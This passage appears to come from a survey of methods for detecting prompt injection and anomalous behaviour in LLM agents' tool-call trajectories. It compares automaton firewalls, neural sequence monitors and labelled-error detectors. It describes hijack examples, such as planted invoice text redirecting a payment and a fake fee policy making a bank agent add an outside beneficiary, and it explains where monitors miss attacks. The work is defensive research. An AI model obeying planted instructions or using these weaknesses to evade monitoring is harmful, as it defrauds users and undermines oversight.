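TraceAegis looks for anomalies in recorded trajectories, but a similar profile can also stop calls before they run. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a firewall for agents that follow structured workflows. Praetor represents normal behaviour as a finite automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. Each state consists of the current tool and up to three tools before it. The firewall blocks any move that never occurred in a normal trajectory.

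For example, a customer-service agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. An injected instruction leads it to try to send an email directly after reading the ticket. Both tools are permitted, but the automaton has no transition from reading to sending, so Praetor blocks the call.

Each move also has limits on its arguments. Numbers must fall within the range seen in training, widened by 5% at each end. Praetor converts free text into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and accepts a new text if its embedding is close enough to the average for the training texts. Arguments with a fixed set of values, and any that the operator marks as sensitive, must match an allowed value exactly.

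Whether Praetor catches the changed account number depends on the type of limit it uses. If it treats account numbers as ordinary numbers, it accepts any account between the lowest and highest in the training data. If it requires an exact match, it blocks account 31, but also the first payment to every new supplier. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead records whether each argument came from the user's prompt, a trusted source or an untrusted one. In the invoice hijack, the account number came from the supplier's invoice instead of the company's register. That source would distinguish it from a new supplier's account that staff had already registered.

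Dang took normal trajectories from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, and attacks from Agent Security Bench, which covers direct and indirect prompt injection, multi-step data theft, poisoned tools and manipulated memory. The customer-service profile used 400 trajectories for training and 100 for testing. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Setting | Attack success with Praetor |
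|---|---|
| Three structured workflows | 2.2% |
| Travel planner | 8.6% |
| Research agent | 12.6% |
| Average of all five scenarios | 5.6% |

In the structured workflows (customer service, operating-system automation and database administration), 79.0% of attacks succeeded without a firewall and 12.8% succeeded against Aegis, a firewall that checks the content of each call. Praetor stopped about 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It let through none of the 3,000 attempted multi-step thefts, but 4.0% of indirect prompt injections succeeded. The travel planner and research agent have more open-ended tasks, so their automata allow more sequences of calls, including more that an attacker can use.

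A plain list of permitted tools would have blocked 42% of the multi-step thefts from the customer-service agent, because they needed a tool that was missing from the profile. That share was 28% for database administration and 15% for operating-system automation. The remaining attacks used a familiar tool at an unfamiliar point, so the automaton was needed to catch them. However, the normal and attack trajectories come from different benchmarks, so some attacks may have looked unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to malice. Dang could have checked this by running harmless tasks from the attack benchmark through the same profile.

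Dang also used attacks to choose the length of the stored history. In a test with 200 attacks that began with three valid steps, all succeeded when the states included one previous tool, 45% succeeded with two and none with three. Longer histories caused more normal tasks to fail. The profile contains only benign trajectories, but Dang chose to include three previous tools based on experiments with attacks, so the results for this kind of attack are probably somewhat optimistic.

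### The interval behind zero successes

Another experiment measured the effect of the sequence rules separately from that of the argument limits. Dang attached 1,000 data-theft attempts to the beginnings of normal trajectories. Only 14 followed a permitted path all the way, so the sequence rules alone stopped 98.6%. Dang then ran these 14 with the actual agent, and the argument limits blocked all of them.

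The failure of all 14 attacks is only weak evidence that the argument limits work. Dang gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 23.2% for the success rate, so the result is compatible with nearly one in four such attacks getting through. Loosely matched parameters remained a weakness in tests with attackers who adapted to the firewall.

The failure rate on normal tasks is also uncertain. Of the 100 normal test tasks, 2 failed because Praetor blocked a call that the agent needed, which gives a failure rate of 2% with a confidence interval of 0.2% to 7.0%. For the company with 10,000 sessions, 9,900 of them normal, this means about 200 failed tasks, but the true number could plausibly be from 20 to 690. The false-positive rate may be higher than the failure rate, because an agent can sometimes finish its task after a block. Praetor blocked 12 calls in the test, so between 2% and 12% of the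 normal trajectories contained a false alarm. Most of the blocked calls belonged to rare tool sequences.

### New attacks and new legitimate work

These experiments support the claim that learned rules can catch new attacks, provided the agent's workflow is fixed and the attack departs from it. TraceAegis found every unseen sequence on the procurement agent, and Praetor was most effective on structured workflows. Although the attacks were new in testing, the agents, their tools and the kinds of normal task were the same as in training.

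Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, studied how much automata can reveal from the order of actions alone. They built automata from twelve public datasets, using successful and failed runs together. Each automaton has one state per type of action plus a starting state, for a total of 7 to 43. They then measured fit, the share of a run's steps that the automaton permits.

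A run's fit to an automaton perfectly separated runs of one dataset from runs of another, with an AUROC of 1.000 for every pair. Within a dataset, it separated failed from successful runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Runs from another dataset are easy to recognise because they use different actions, whereas failed runs mostly use the same actions in a permitted order. The automata were trained on failed runs too, so this isn't a direct test of benign-only training, but it does show that a run can fit an automaton perfectly and still fail.

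Cho and colleagues also made single changes to real runs. The automata rejected 77% to 100% of runs with an action replaced, inserted or swapped with its neighbour, but only 61% to 98% of runs with an action removed. Omissions matter for security because an injected instruction may tell an agent to skip a check. An automaton that stores only the previous action can't detect an omission if the actions on either side of it sometimes occur consecutively in normal runs.

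They predicted failure much better, with an AUROC of up to 0.94, by training a classifier on features such as how improbable each step was and how often the agent visited each state. But the classifier needed examples labelled as successes and failures. *PrefixGuard*, which also used labelled outcomes, found that small automata kept about 91% of the performance of a neural failure monitor on average. A small automaton can therefore be a useful summary of a trajectory even when its list of permitted moves isn't enough to judge the trajectory.

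The rules that catch a new attack also reject new legitimate work. The invoice agent issues a refund in about one session in a thousand, and Praetor discards states seen fewer than three times in training. The chance of three or more refunds in 400 normal trajectories is less than 1%, so Praetor would almost certainly block the first refund after deployment. Lowering the minimum would admit more rare tasks, but also any rare attack in the training data.

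More training data helps if the agent's tools stay the same. When Dang increased the number of normal trajectories from 500 to 5,000, the share of normal tasks that failed dropped from 2.0% to 0.2%, while attack success was 2.6%. But when Dang replaced a fifth of the tools, 24% of normal tasks failed. Adding 350 new sequences that a person had approved reduced this to 3.8% and took an estimated 8.75 hours of an analyst's time. An operator who makes a change like this every month would have to repeat that work each time, or accept a firewall that makes about one in four normal tasks fail.

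Other systems have the same problem. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns access rules from normal runs and was tested with 80 benign and 20 misleading inputs across two agents. Half of the benign inputs it wrongly rejected were unusually long or took unusually long to process, and the rest departed from known workflows. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* criticises TraceAegis for needing labelled templates for each scenario, although the labels only have to confirm that the trajectories are normal.

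Training trajectories taken from logs of real work include the rare tasks that a profile needs, but may also include attacks. Dang recommends recording normal behaviour in an isolated environment with prepared requests, which keeps attackers out but limits the profile to tasks that the developers thought of. In TraceAegis, new trajectories can add relationships between tools but never remove them, so any relationships added by a hijacked trajectory stay in the profile until the operator rebuilds it.

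Changing the agent's language model may be less disruptive than changing its tools. On three customer-service benchmarks, Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the runs of four models, and it fitted all four perfectly. Automata built separately for each model shared 80% to 92% of their transitions. The remaining transitions could still cause many false alarms if an operator trained a strict firewall on one model and then switched to another.

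A system can also derive the permitted actions from the current task instead of from past behaviour. *Sapien* (2026) generates an automaton for each task from the user's prompt and the tools' documentation. It can also carry results from one call to the next, so a rule could require the invoice agent to pay the account that look_up_supplier returned. Such a system could allow a first refund because the user asked for it, but it must predict which tools the task will need. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a list of permitted tools based on a plan for each task blocked 16.2% of benign tasks, mostly because the plan omitted a tool the agent needed.

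## Experiments with neural sequence models trained on normal trajectories

An automaton either permits a sequence or rejects it, whereas a neural network trained on the same normal trajectories gives it a score. A sequence missing from the training data can therefore still pass if it resembles those in the data. This could reduce the false alarms that stored rules raise on rare legitimate tasks, but attacks that resemble normal work may pass too. Which sequences count as similar depends on the training objective, the quantity the network is trained to minimise. Monitors trained only on benign trajectories have used three objectives: the error in predicting the next action, the error in reconstructing the trajectory, and a contrastive loss, which brings the representations of matching items together and pushes others apart.

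### Predicting the next action

A network that predicts the next action gives every available tool a probability at each step. The monitor's score is the mean negative log-probability of the m calls that the agent actually made:

f(τ) = −(1/m) Σₜ log P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁).

This is the sum of surprises from the theory of anomaly detection, divided by the number of calls so that length alone doesn't give a trajectory a high score. Suppose a network trained on the invoice agent's normal sessions gives these probabilities.

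| Trajectory | Probability of each call | Score |
|---|---|---|
| read_invoice, look_up_supplier, schedule_payment | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.145 |
| read_invoice, export_suppliers, send_email | 0.9, 0.02, 0.1 | 2.11 |

With natural logarithms, the three calls in the ordinary payment contribute 0.105, 0.223 and 0.105, for a mean of 0.145. The theft of the supplier list contributes 0.105, 3.912 and 2.303, for a mean of 2.11. A threshold of 1 would separate the two. However, if the network assigns issue_refund a probability of 0.001 after the look-up, a legitimate refund scores 2.41, higher than the theft. The payment to account 31 uses the same tools as an ordinary payment, so it also scores 0.145.

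Averaging can hide a single unlikely call in a long trajectory. If an agent makes twenty calls, one with a probability of 0.02 and the rest with a probability of 0.9, the mean negative log-probability is only 0.30. A legitimate trajectory in which every call has a probability of 0.7 scores 0.36, so any threshold that flags the first trajectory also flags the second.

Du, Li and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *DeepLog* by judging each event separately. They reduced each system log message to its fixed text, so two messages that differ only in a number of seconds count as the same event. They then trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, to predict each event from the ten before it. DeepLog ranks all possible events by probability and raises an alarm if the actual event is not among the top nine, so one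 surprising event triggers an alarm however long the session is.

### What logs, taxis and ships suggest about agents

In their main test, Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions from the logs of a distributed file system, which had 29 kinds of event. They tested it on over 550,000 normal sessions as well as abnormal ones. DeepLog had an F1 score of 0.96 and raised 833 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.15%. At that rate, most alarms would be real even if only 1% of sessions were attacks.

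These logs are probably much more regular than an agent's trajectories. The network's top prediction was correct for 88.9% of normal events, and its top five predictions included the actual event 99.8% of the time. A much simpler method, which counts how often each event follows the one before it, had an F1 of 0.94, so the neural network added little on this dataset. However, the counting method became much worse when it used a longer history.

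DeepLog had more difficulty when Du and colleagues tested it on a supercomputer's logs, in which many kinds of event appear only during certain periods. After training on the first 1% of normal entries, it found every anomaly but had a false-positive rate of 40.1%. Training on the first 10% reduced this only to 38.2%. When a simulated user reported each false alarm and the network learned from the correction, the two rates fell to 1.7% and 1.1%. Praetor needed similar corrections after Dang replaced a fifth of its agent's tools.

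DeepLog uses separate neural networks to predict the numerical values in each kind of message. When the researchers slowed the computer network, these models detected virtual machines that took unusually long to build. Unlike account numbers, build times have a normal range. In a set of network security logs, DeepLog detected a denial-of-service attack, three port scans and a socially engineered attack, but missed the first appearance of a computer with an undocumented address. The invoice hijack is similar because the agent makes a familiar call with one unfamiliar value.

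Unlike a program, whose log follows from its code, an agent chooses actions to reach a goal. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) monitors these choices using imitation learning, in which a network learns to act as the agents in its training data did. It treats the network's raw output for each action as an estimate of that action's value. It then computes two features over a sliding window: how far the chosen actions fall short of the best available ones, and whether the estimated value of the agent's situation rises over time, as it should if the agent is approaching its goal. A standard outlier detector draws a boundary around the features of normal trajectories and flags anything outside it.

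Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lunar lander, taxis in Chengdu and ships off the coast of Australia. For the taxis and ships, they replaced 60% of a normal route with a detour. For the lander, they used controllers that performed poorly.

| Dataset | Normal behaviour | Share of anomalies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | One goal, no noise | 5% | 0.998 |
| Taxis | Three destinations, limited to roads | 14.3% | 0.804 |
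| Ships | Many destinations, open water | 9.1% | 0.396 |

Precision for the ships was 0.287, so about seven in ten alarms were false. Anomalies were rarest in the lander test, where the monitor did best, so their rarity can't explain the difference between the datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the ships' varied destinations, speeds and routes. This fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to choose a narrow task. The methods may do somewhat worse on unfamiliar anomalies than these results suggest, because the researchers tuned each method's settings for the best F1, which requires labelled examples.

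Next-action prediction is still used on ordinary software. *WADE* (2026) trains an LSTM on benign runs of programs in WebAssembly, a format for code that runs in web browsers, to predict which function each program will call next. Like the results for logs and ships, this is only indirect evidence about language-model agents.

Sampling the agent's own model again at the same step also gives an estimate of how likely an action is, without training a separate network. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) compares the tools and arguments in four generated outputs per step. If three of the four contain the same call, agreement is 0.75 and uncertainty is 0.25. This measures how much the model's outputs vary, which is different from whether an action is malicious. If the small print in an invoice leads the model to pay account 31 in all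 four outputs, the uncertainty will be zero.

### Reconstructing the trajectory and matching it to the task

A reconstruction monitor uses an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses the trajectory into a short list of numbers and a decoder that tries to rebuild the trajectory from it. Each step enters the encoder as an embedding xₜ, and the decoder returns an approximation x̂ₜ. The score is the mean squared distance between them:

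f(τ) = (1/m) Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖².

Because the compressed version has limited room, the network learns to use it for patterns common in normal trajectories. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. The network might rebuild a payment step (0.9, 0.1) as (0.8, 0.2), with a squared distance of 0.02. It might rebuild an unfamiliar email step (0.1, 0.9) as (0.7, 0.3), which is closer to the payment steps it was trained on, with a squared distance of 0.72. If the other two steps in each trajectory have errors of 0.02, the average error is 0.02 for the ordinary payment and about 0.25 for the theft.

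If the compressed version is too large, the network may be able to rebuild attacks as well as normal steps, but if it is too small, long but legitimate trajectories will have large errors. Reconstruction also depends on what the embedding preserves. Two payment steps that differ only in the last two digits of an account number may have almost the same embedding, and then the network will rebuild both about equally well.

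Neither of these objectives has to take account of the user's request. Contrastive matching does. One network turns the task into a vector v, another turns the trajectory into a vector w, and training moves the two closer together than v is to the vector w′ of a trajectory from a different task. A common form is the triplet loss:

loss = max(0, d(v, w) − d(v, w′) + margin),

where d is distance. Suppose that the task "pay this invoice" is 0.4 from its own trajectory and 1.1 from that of a refund, and that the margin is 1. The loss is 0.4 − 1.1 + 1 = 0.3. Training reduces it to zero once the refund is at least 1 further away than the payment. After training, a large distance between a task and its trajectory suggests that the agent has done something other than what the user asked.

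This could help with the refund in the invoice example, which is rare but matches a request for a refund. But the objective doesn't directly teach the network to recognise attacks, because the mismatched pairs in training are normal trajectories attached to the wrong tasks. A hijack that turns a request to pay an invoice into a bulk export of supplier data might look like such a mismatch, while a payment to account 31 still looks like the payment of an invoice.

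### How Trajectory Guard combines them

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) combines reconstruction with contrastive matching to monitor language-model agents. A small existing language model first turns the task and each step into 384-number embeddings. The task tower, a small neural network, reduces the task's embedding to a 128-number vector. The trajectory tower uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, to read the steps in order and compress them into another 128-number vector. A GRU decoder then tries to rebuild the steps from the trajectory vector.

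The loss is

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction.

The contrastive part is a triplet loss with a margin of 1. Advani trained the network on batches of 16 pairs, so each task could be mismatched with the 15 other trajectories in its batch. This provides many mismatched pairs without anyone having to write abnormal examples.

The training set had 5,752 normal trajectories from two public collections. In one, a trajectory is a list of commands in plain language, such as checking roaming charges and then adding international calling. In the other, it is a list of structured tool calls. The examples in the paper don't include observations, so the monitor checks whether a plan suits the task and is coherent. It can't directly detect planted instructions or mismatches like the one between account 31 and the supplier register.

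To make anomalies for testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three steps that were plausible in form but wrong for the task. In one example, an agent handling a family's phone contract also searches for new applications to download. The test set contained 1,000 normal trajectories and 836 of these synthetic anomalies.

GPT-5 also generated the anomalies that Advani used to set the alarm threshold. The validation set paired 1,015 normal trajectories with corrupted versions, and Advani chose the threshold with the highest F1 on this set. The network was trained only on normal trajectories, but its threshold was tuned on anomalies of the same type and from the same source as those in the test set, although the test trajectories themselves were new.

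On the synthetic test, Trajectory Guard had a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.92. F1 was 0.94 on the structured tool calls and 0.88 on the plain-language commands. The overall precision and recall imply about 50 false alarms on the 1,000 normal trajectories, a false-positive rate of about 5%.

### What the ablation and the baselines add

Training with both parts of the loss gave an F1 of 0.92 on the validation set, compared with 0.82 for the contrastive loss alone and 0.75 for the reconstruction loss alone, possibly because the two parts catch different faults. A sensible series of steps for the wrong task should be easy to reconstruct but far from the request, while an incoherent series on the right topic may be close to the request but hard to reconstruct. The paper doesn't test this explanation, since it doesn't break the results down by type of anomaly.

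Advani also tested simpler detectors that average the embeddings of all the steps and look for outliers. Averaging loses the order of the steps and dilutes anomalies, since one strange step out of ten contributes only a tenth of the average. The best of these detectors, a variational autoencoder, had an F1 of 0.69. Its alarms were correct 86% of the time, but it missed 43% of the anomalies.

The other two detectors that averaged embeddings, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest, had F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.53. Flagging every trajectory in this test would give an F1 of about 0.63, because 46% of the trajectories were anomalous. The two detectors' precision, 0.45 and 0.43, was about what random alarms would give. The comparison shows that averaging embeddings works poorly, but a detector could beat these two baselines without being good.

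Counting steps would have been a more informative baseline. Each synthetic anomaly has one to three more steps than the normal trajectory it came from. In the paper's two examples, the count rises from four to six and from two to four. Normal trajectories vary in length, so counting alone might not work well, but the network could have used length as a cue. The paper doesn't measure how much length contributed to the network's results. An attacker could remove this cue by replacing a step instead of adding one.

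The monitor performed worse on longer trajectories, with F1 falling from 0.96 on those of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more. Advani attributes the drop to the fixed size of the compressed vector. The encoder has to fit 1,152 numbers into 128 for three steps, and 4,224 into 128 for eleven. Long normal trajectories become harder to rebuild, so the monitor raises more false alarms on them. This is a serious limitation for agents that make dozens of calls on one task.

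### Why recall alone cannot show discrimination

Trajectory Guard's tests on outside data come closer to measuring how well it detects novel attacks. Advani took 3,802 anomalous trajectories from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and another 184 from Who&When, a collection of failures in multi-agent systems. The monitor had not seen data from either source before. It flagged 86% of the RAS-Eval trajectories and 92% of those from Who&When.

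Neither test set contains any normal trajectories, as Abbasi and colleagues note in their audit of such evaluations, so the high recall has at least two possible explanations. The monitor may have detected what was wrong with the trajectories, or it may have flagged them because their tools, format or length differed from its training data. If the second explanation is right, it would flag successful runs from the same sources about as often.

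The published results do not establish how often the monitor would flag normal trajectories from RAS-Eval's agents. If it flagged 50 out of 1,000, its recall of 0.86 would be strong evidence that it can detect unfamiliar anomalies, but if it flagged 860, its alarms would not help distinguish anomalous trajectories from normal ones.

The same problem affects the comparison with LLM judges. Advani gave four language models the task and the plan and asked them to flag steps that were irrelevant, contradictory or out of order. The false-positive rates in the table are estimates based on the precision and recall published for the synthetic test.

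| Monitor | F1, synthetic | False-positive rate, synthetic | Recall, RAS-Eval | Recall, Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | about 5% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.95 | about 6% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | about 10% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.85 | about 23% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | about 17% | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Even without training on these trajectories or a tuned threshold, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest F1 on the synthetic test and higher recall than Trajectory Guard on both outside test sets. Stronger language models have since become available. DeepSeek's model caught every failure in Who&When but also flagged nearly a quarter of the normal trajectories in the synthetic test, so recall needs to be reported with the false-positive rate.

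Trajectory Guard raised the fewest false alarms of the five. At a 1% anomaly rate, its precision would be about 16%, compared with 14% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the judge's advantage in F1 would disappear when anomalies are rare. The difference is small enough that rounding in the published figures makes it uncertain. Advani argues for the smaller model mainly because it is faster, taking 32 milliseconds per trajectory while the judges take over half a second.

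### Learning from altered copies of normal workflows

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a contrastive objective that compares trajectories with altered copies of themselves. It first turns each trajectory into a graph. Each node is a step, labelled with the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. The edges record the order of steps, the flow of data and the delegation of work between agents. One encoder processes the node labels, and a separate one processes the shape of the graph, such as how many later steps depend on each node.

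For every normal graph, the method makes a positive copy by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as by paraphrasing a note or swapping two independent steps. It also makes negative copies, each of which departs from the patterns of normal work in one of four ways: an agent acts outside its role, a step takes data from an unusual source, a hand-off between steps is missing or added, or a loop runs too long.

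Training makes each graph similar to its positive copy and dissimilar from its negative copies and from other normal graphs. For one graph, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/T) / Σ exp(sim(h, h′)/T) ],

where h is the graph's vector, h⁺ is that of its positive copy, and the sum runs over the positive copy and all the graphs to be pushed away. The function sim is cosine similarity, and T is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. With T = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to the positive copy and 0.5 to a single negative copy gives a loss of 0.37. If training lowers the similarity to the negative copy to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.18. Skynet computes this loss for both encoders and adds them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

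After training, Skynet groups the vectors of normal graphs into 150 clusters. The score of a new run is the squared distance from its vector z to the nearest cluster centre cₖ:

f(τ) = minₖ ‖z − cₖ‖².

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using the scores of normal training runs, so unlike Advani they needed no anomalies at this stage. They call the training benign-only because it includes no recorded attacks or failures. But they chose the four regularities because known kinds of anomaly tend to break them. For example, prompt injection often violates expectations about roles and data sources. The negative copies are therefore a kind of synthetic anomaly, and training on them partly prepares Skynet for attacks that break the same regularities, even though the training data contains no recorded attacks.

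Skynet might detect the invoice hijack even though its graphs don't describe the contents of arguments. Like *Agent-Sentry*, it records where data come from, so the hijack's graph would lack the usual edge from look_up_supplier to schedule_payment. This would work only if the log traced individual values from one call to the next.

### Skynet's results on unseen anomaly types

Zhang and colleagues trained Skynet on 4,494 normal runs from three simulated environments that involve household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They tested it on 562 other normal runs and on 808 anomalous runs from three public benchmarks.

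| Test set | Anomalous runs | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (attacks) | 111 | 100% |
| AgentErrorBench (failures without an attacker) | 200 | 100% |
| ATBench (attacks and failures) | 497 | 82.7% |
| All three | 808 | 89.4% |

The false-positive rate was 0.89% (5 of the 562 normal runs). With so few false alarms, the rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.1%. Even the upper end is well below the 5% that Trajectory Guard's results imply, although the two studies used different data.

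However, the normal and anomalous runs come from different collections, as in Dang's tests of Praetor, a problem that Abbasi and colleagues also point out. A monitor could achieve these results by recognising which collection a run belongs to. Cho and colleagues showed how easy that can be when their automata perfectly separated the runs of every pair of datasets. Skynet's perfect recall on all 17 failure categories in AgentErrorBench fits this explanation, because faults as different as hallucination, inefficient planning and reaching a step limit are unlikely to be equally obvious in a graph of labels and edges.

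To limit shortcuts, the researchers removed raw text from the inputs of the graph-based methods they compared with Skynet and adjusted for graph size. AgentErrorBench also includes runs in two of the three environments used for training, so its subject matter partly overlaps with that of the training runs. But action types, tools and recording habits can still reveal a run's source. Guardian, one of the competing methods, found every anomaly in the first two test sets with a false-positive rate of 0.18%, but only 18% of those in ATBench. This suggests the first two sets are easy to tell from the normal runs for reasons that don't apply to other anomalies.

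Testing Skynet on successful runs from the same collections as the anomalies would help settle the question. Without that test, its false-positive rate applies only to new examples of the environments it was trained on.

The choice of normal examples also matters within a collection. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 clusters with a single centre, recall fell from 94.8% to 65.6%. If one centre represents very different kinds of work, the threshold must be wide enough to include them all, so it also lets in many anomalies. For the invoice agent, separate clusters could keep refunds from looking like strange payments. But a training set of this size would contain only four or five refunds, and the clustering might not give them a separate centre.

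The other ablations are less conclusive. Removing the negative copies lowered recall from 94.8% to 90.7% and raised the false-positive rate from 0.71% to 1.07%, or from four false alarms to six. Removing the encoder for the graph's shape lowered recall to 90.6%. But the complete system, which had a recall of 94.8% in this experiment, had only 89.4% in the main one, on the same data. Only the effect of the clusters is clearly larger than this variation between runs.

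It is also hard to tell whether the contrastive objective is better than reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues compared Skynet with F-GAE, a graph autoencoder that scores runs by reconstruction error. On ATBench, F-GAE had slightly higher recall than Skynet (84.3% compared with 82.7%) and a reported false-positive rate of 2.1%. But F-GAE's reported accuracy and precision on that test imply a rate of about 7% or 8%. Skynet has a large advantage if the implied rate is right, but the difference is modest if the reported rate is right.

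Comparisons within ATBench are more informative because all its anomalies come from one collection. Skynet caught all 25 cases of malicious tool execution and 94.9% of 39 direct prompt injections, in which the attacker addresses the agent directly. It caught only 74.0% of 77 indirect prompt injections, the lowest rate of the eight categories. Zhang and colleagues explain that these runs and the agents' own failures most closely resemble normal workflows, and they recommend adding checks on the content of the steps.

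If these rates held for the company with 10,000 sessions and 100 indirect injections, Skynet would catch 74 of the injections and raise about 88 false alarms, for a precision of 46%. Given the uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone, precision could plausibly be from about 26% to 71%. It could be lower still if invoice and refund tasks resemble Skynet's training tasks less than the 562 normal test runs did.

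## Experiments with monitors trained on labelled errors and attacks

With benign-only training, developers have to guess how far from normal a trajectory must be to trigger an alarm. A monitor trained on labelled examples of both good and bad trajectories can learn where the boundary is, such as between a rare refund and a theft. Labels can also mark the step where a trajectory went wrong, so the monitor can learn to locate the fault. An operator who knows the step can undo what followed it and keep the rest.

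Labelled examples are hard to get. Abbasi and colleagues point out that most agent-security benchmarks measure how often attacks succeed against live agents and don't supply labelled trajectories for training. Researchers therefore generate examples, usually with a language model, but a monitor may learn patterns that come from the generation method. For example, if every synthetic theft in the training data sends files to the same fake address, a monitor could memorise that address, get a perfect score on test data from the same source, and miss every theft that uses a different address.

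### Corrupting one step of a correct trajectory

To train TrajAD, Liu and colleagues started with 37,625 successful runs from AgentBank, a public collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and embodied AI, in which agents act in simulated physical surroundings. They used a language model to check the runs and kept the 34,436 with coherent reasoning. They then corrupted one step of each run, usually near the middle, and had a strong language model write the remaining steps as if the error had happened. After a reasoning error, for example, the agent continues to follow the faulty reasoning.

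The corruptions fall into three types of roughly equal size. The invoice examples are illustrations.

| Error type | How the researchers create it | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | Insert flawed reasoning, a wrong tool or an invalid argument | The agent enters the invoice number as the amount |
| Process inefficiency | Insert a loop or detour that doesn't change the outcome | The agent looks up the same supplier twice |
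| Unwarranted continuation | Remove a tool the task needs, or announce that the task is complete, and have the agent carry on | The agent schedules a second payment after the first is confirmed |

Liu and colleagues paired each of 31,742 corrupted runs with its original to make TrajBench, a dataset of 63,484 trajectories, half of which are normal. Human reviewers checked 500 of the trajectories and agreed with the automatic labels on the type of error in 96.2% of cases and on the faulty step in 94.5%.

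The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to read a trajectory X and write a short report consisting of a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. Training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th piece of the correct report. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct verdict and 0.5 to the correct step number, these contribute 0.11 and 0.69 to the loss, so training will mostly improve the step number. To save computation, the researchers kept the original model fixed and trained small added matrices that make up 1.8% of its parameters.

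### Detecting an error is easier than locating it

Liu and colleagues measured detection by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous trajectories. They counted a fault as located only if the model identified the right step and described the error in words similar to the reference answer. They added the second condition because models could identify the right step about 71.5% of the time, often by guessing.

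| Test data | Model | Macro-F1 | Exact localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five domains | Qwen3-4B, untrained | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| All five domains | TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Embodied AI only | Qwen3-4B, untrained | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| Embodied AI only | TrajAD, trained on the other four domains | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| Embodied AI only | TrajAD, trained on all five | 83.8% | 52.5% |

Training clearly helped. The gain in localisation is probably somewhat exaggerated, though, because the fine-tuned model had seen thousands of reference descriptions and could imitate their wording, while the untrained model had seen none.

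The test on embodied AI is the more interesting one because its tasks and actions were new to the monitor. It detected anomalies almost as well as when the domain was included in training, but its score for locating them was 14 points lower.

However, only the domain was new. The same procedure produced the same three types of error. In every anomalous trajectory, a language model wrote the steps after the error, whereas the normal trajectories came unaltered from AgentBank. If the model's style differs from AgentBank's, a monitor could use the change of style as a cue in any domain. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by regenerating the second half of some normal runs without introducing an error and counting how many TrajAD flagged.

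More examples of the same kind did not always help either. Macro-F1 peaked at 85.3% with 50,000 trajectories and fell to 81.8% with the full dataset. A model twice the size, trained on the full dataset, reached only 79.0%.

TrajBench contains procedural errors, not attacks, so none of these figures measures recall on hijacked trajectories. A hijacked trajectory can be free of procedural errors, as in the payment to account 31. TrajAD might detect that the account doesn't match the register, since its input includes arguments and observations, but its developers didn't test it on planted instructions.

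The monitor would also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Its precision and recall are both about 83% on balanced data, which suggests it misjudges roughly one trajectory in six. If that rate applies to normal trajectories, the company with 10,000 sessions, 100 of them anomalous, would get about 1,700 false alarms, and only about 5% of all alarms would be correct. This may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the agent go back a step and try again, but not if a person has to investigate each one.

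### Four labels for the steps of a hijack

AgentDrift provides step labels for attacks. In one of its trajectories, a customer asks a bank's agent to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees.

| Step | Tool | Observation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | check_credit_score | A score of 750, eligible for a loan | Benign |
| 2 | get_balance | A balance of $5,000 | Benign |
| 3 | get_fees | A $500 fee, and a fake policy that tells the agent to send sensitive information to an outside address | Injection point |
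| 4 | add_beneficiary | Confirmation that the outside address is now a beneficiary | Hijacked |

The third call is legitimate, but it is labelled "injection point" because its observation contains the planted text and the agent then obeys it. If the agent had refused, the third step would be labelled "failed injection" and any later steps would be benign. The labels therefore distinguish being exposed to an attack from being hijacked. The operator can also tell from them that the fee service should be distrusted and the new beneficiary removed.

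Pinjari and Saint-Germain had one language model, Llama-3.3-70B, write each trajectory together with its labels, following instructions that specified a pattern for each category. In a full hijack, every step after the injection point serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, one or two steps do so before the agent recovers, and in a delayed hijack, a single step does so, with benign steps before and after it. The method depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. When the first draft described the labels loosely, fewer than one in ten attacked trajectories had correct labels. After rewriting the instructions and generating the final data, the researchers read 1,200 trajectories and found that 99.6% of the labels were correct.

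### How DriftNet learns both the verdict and the steps

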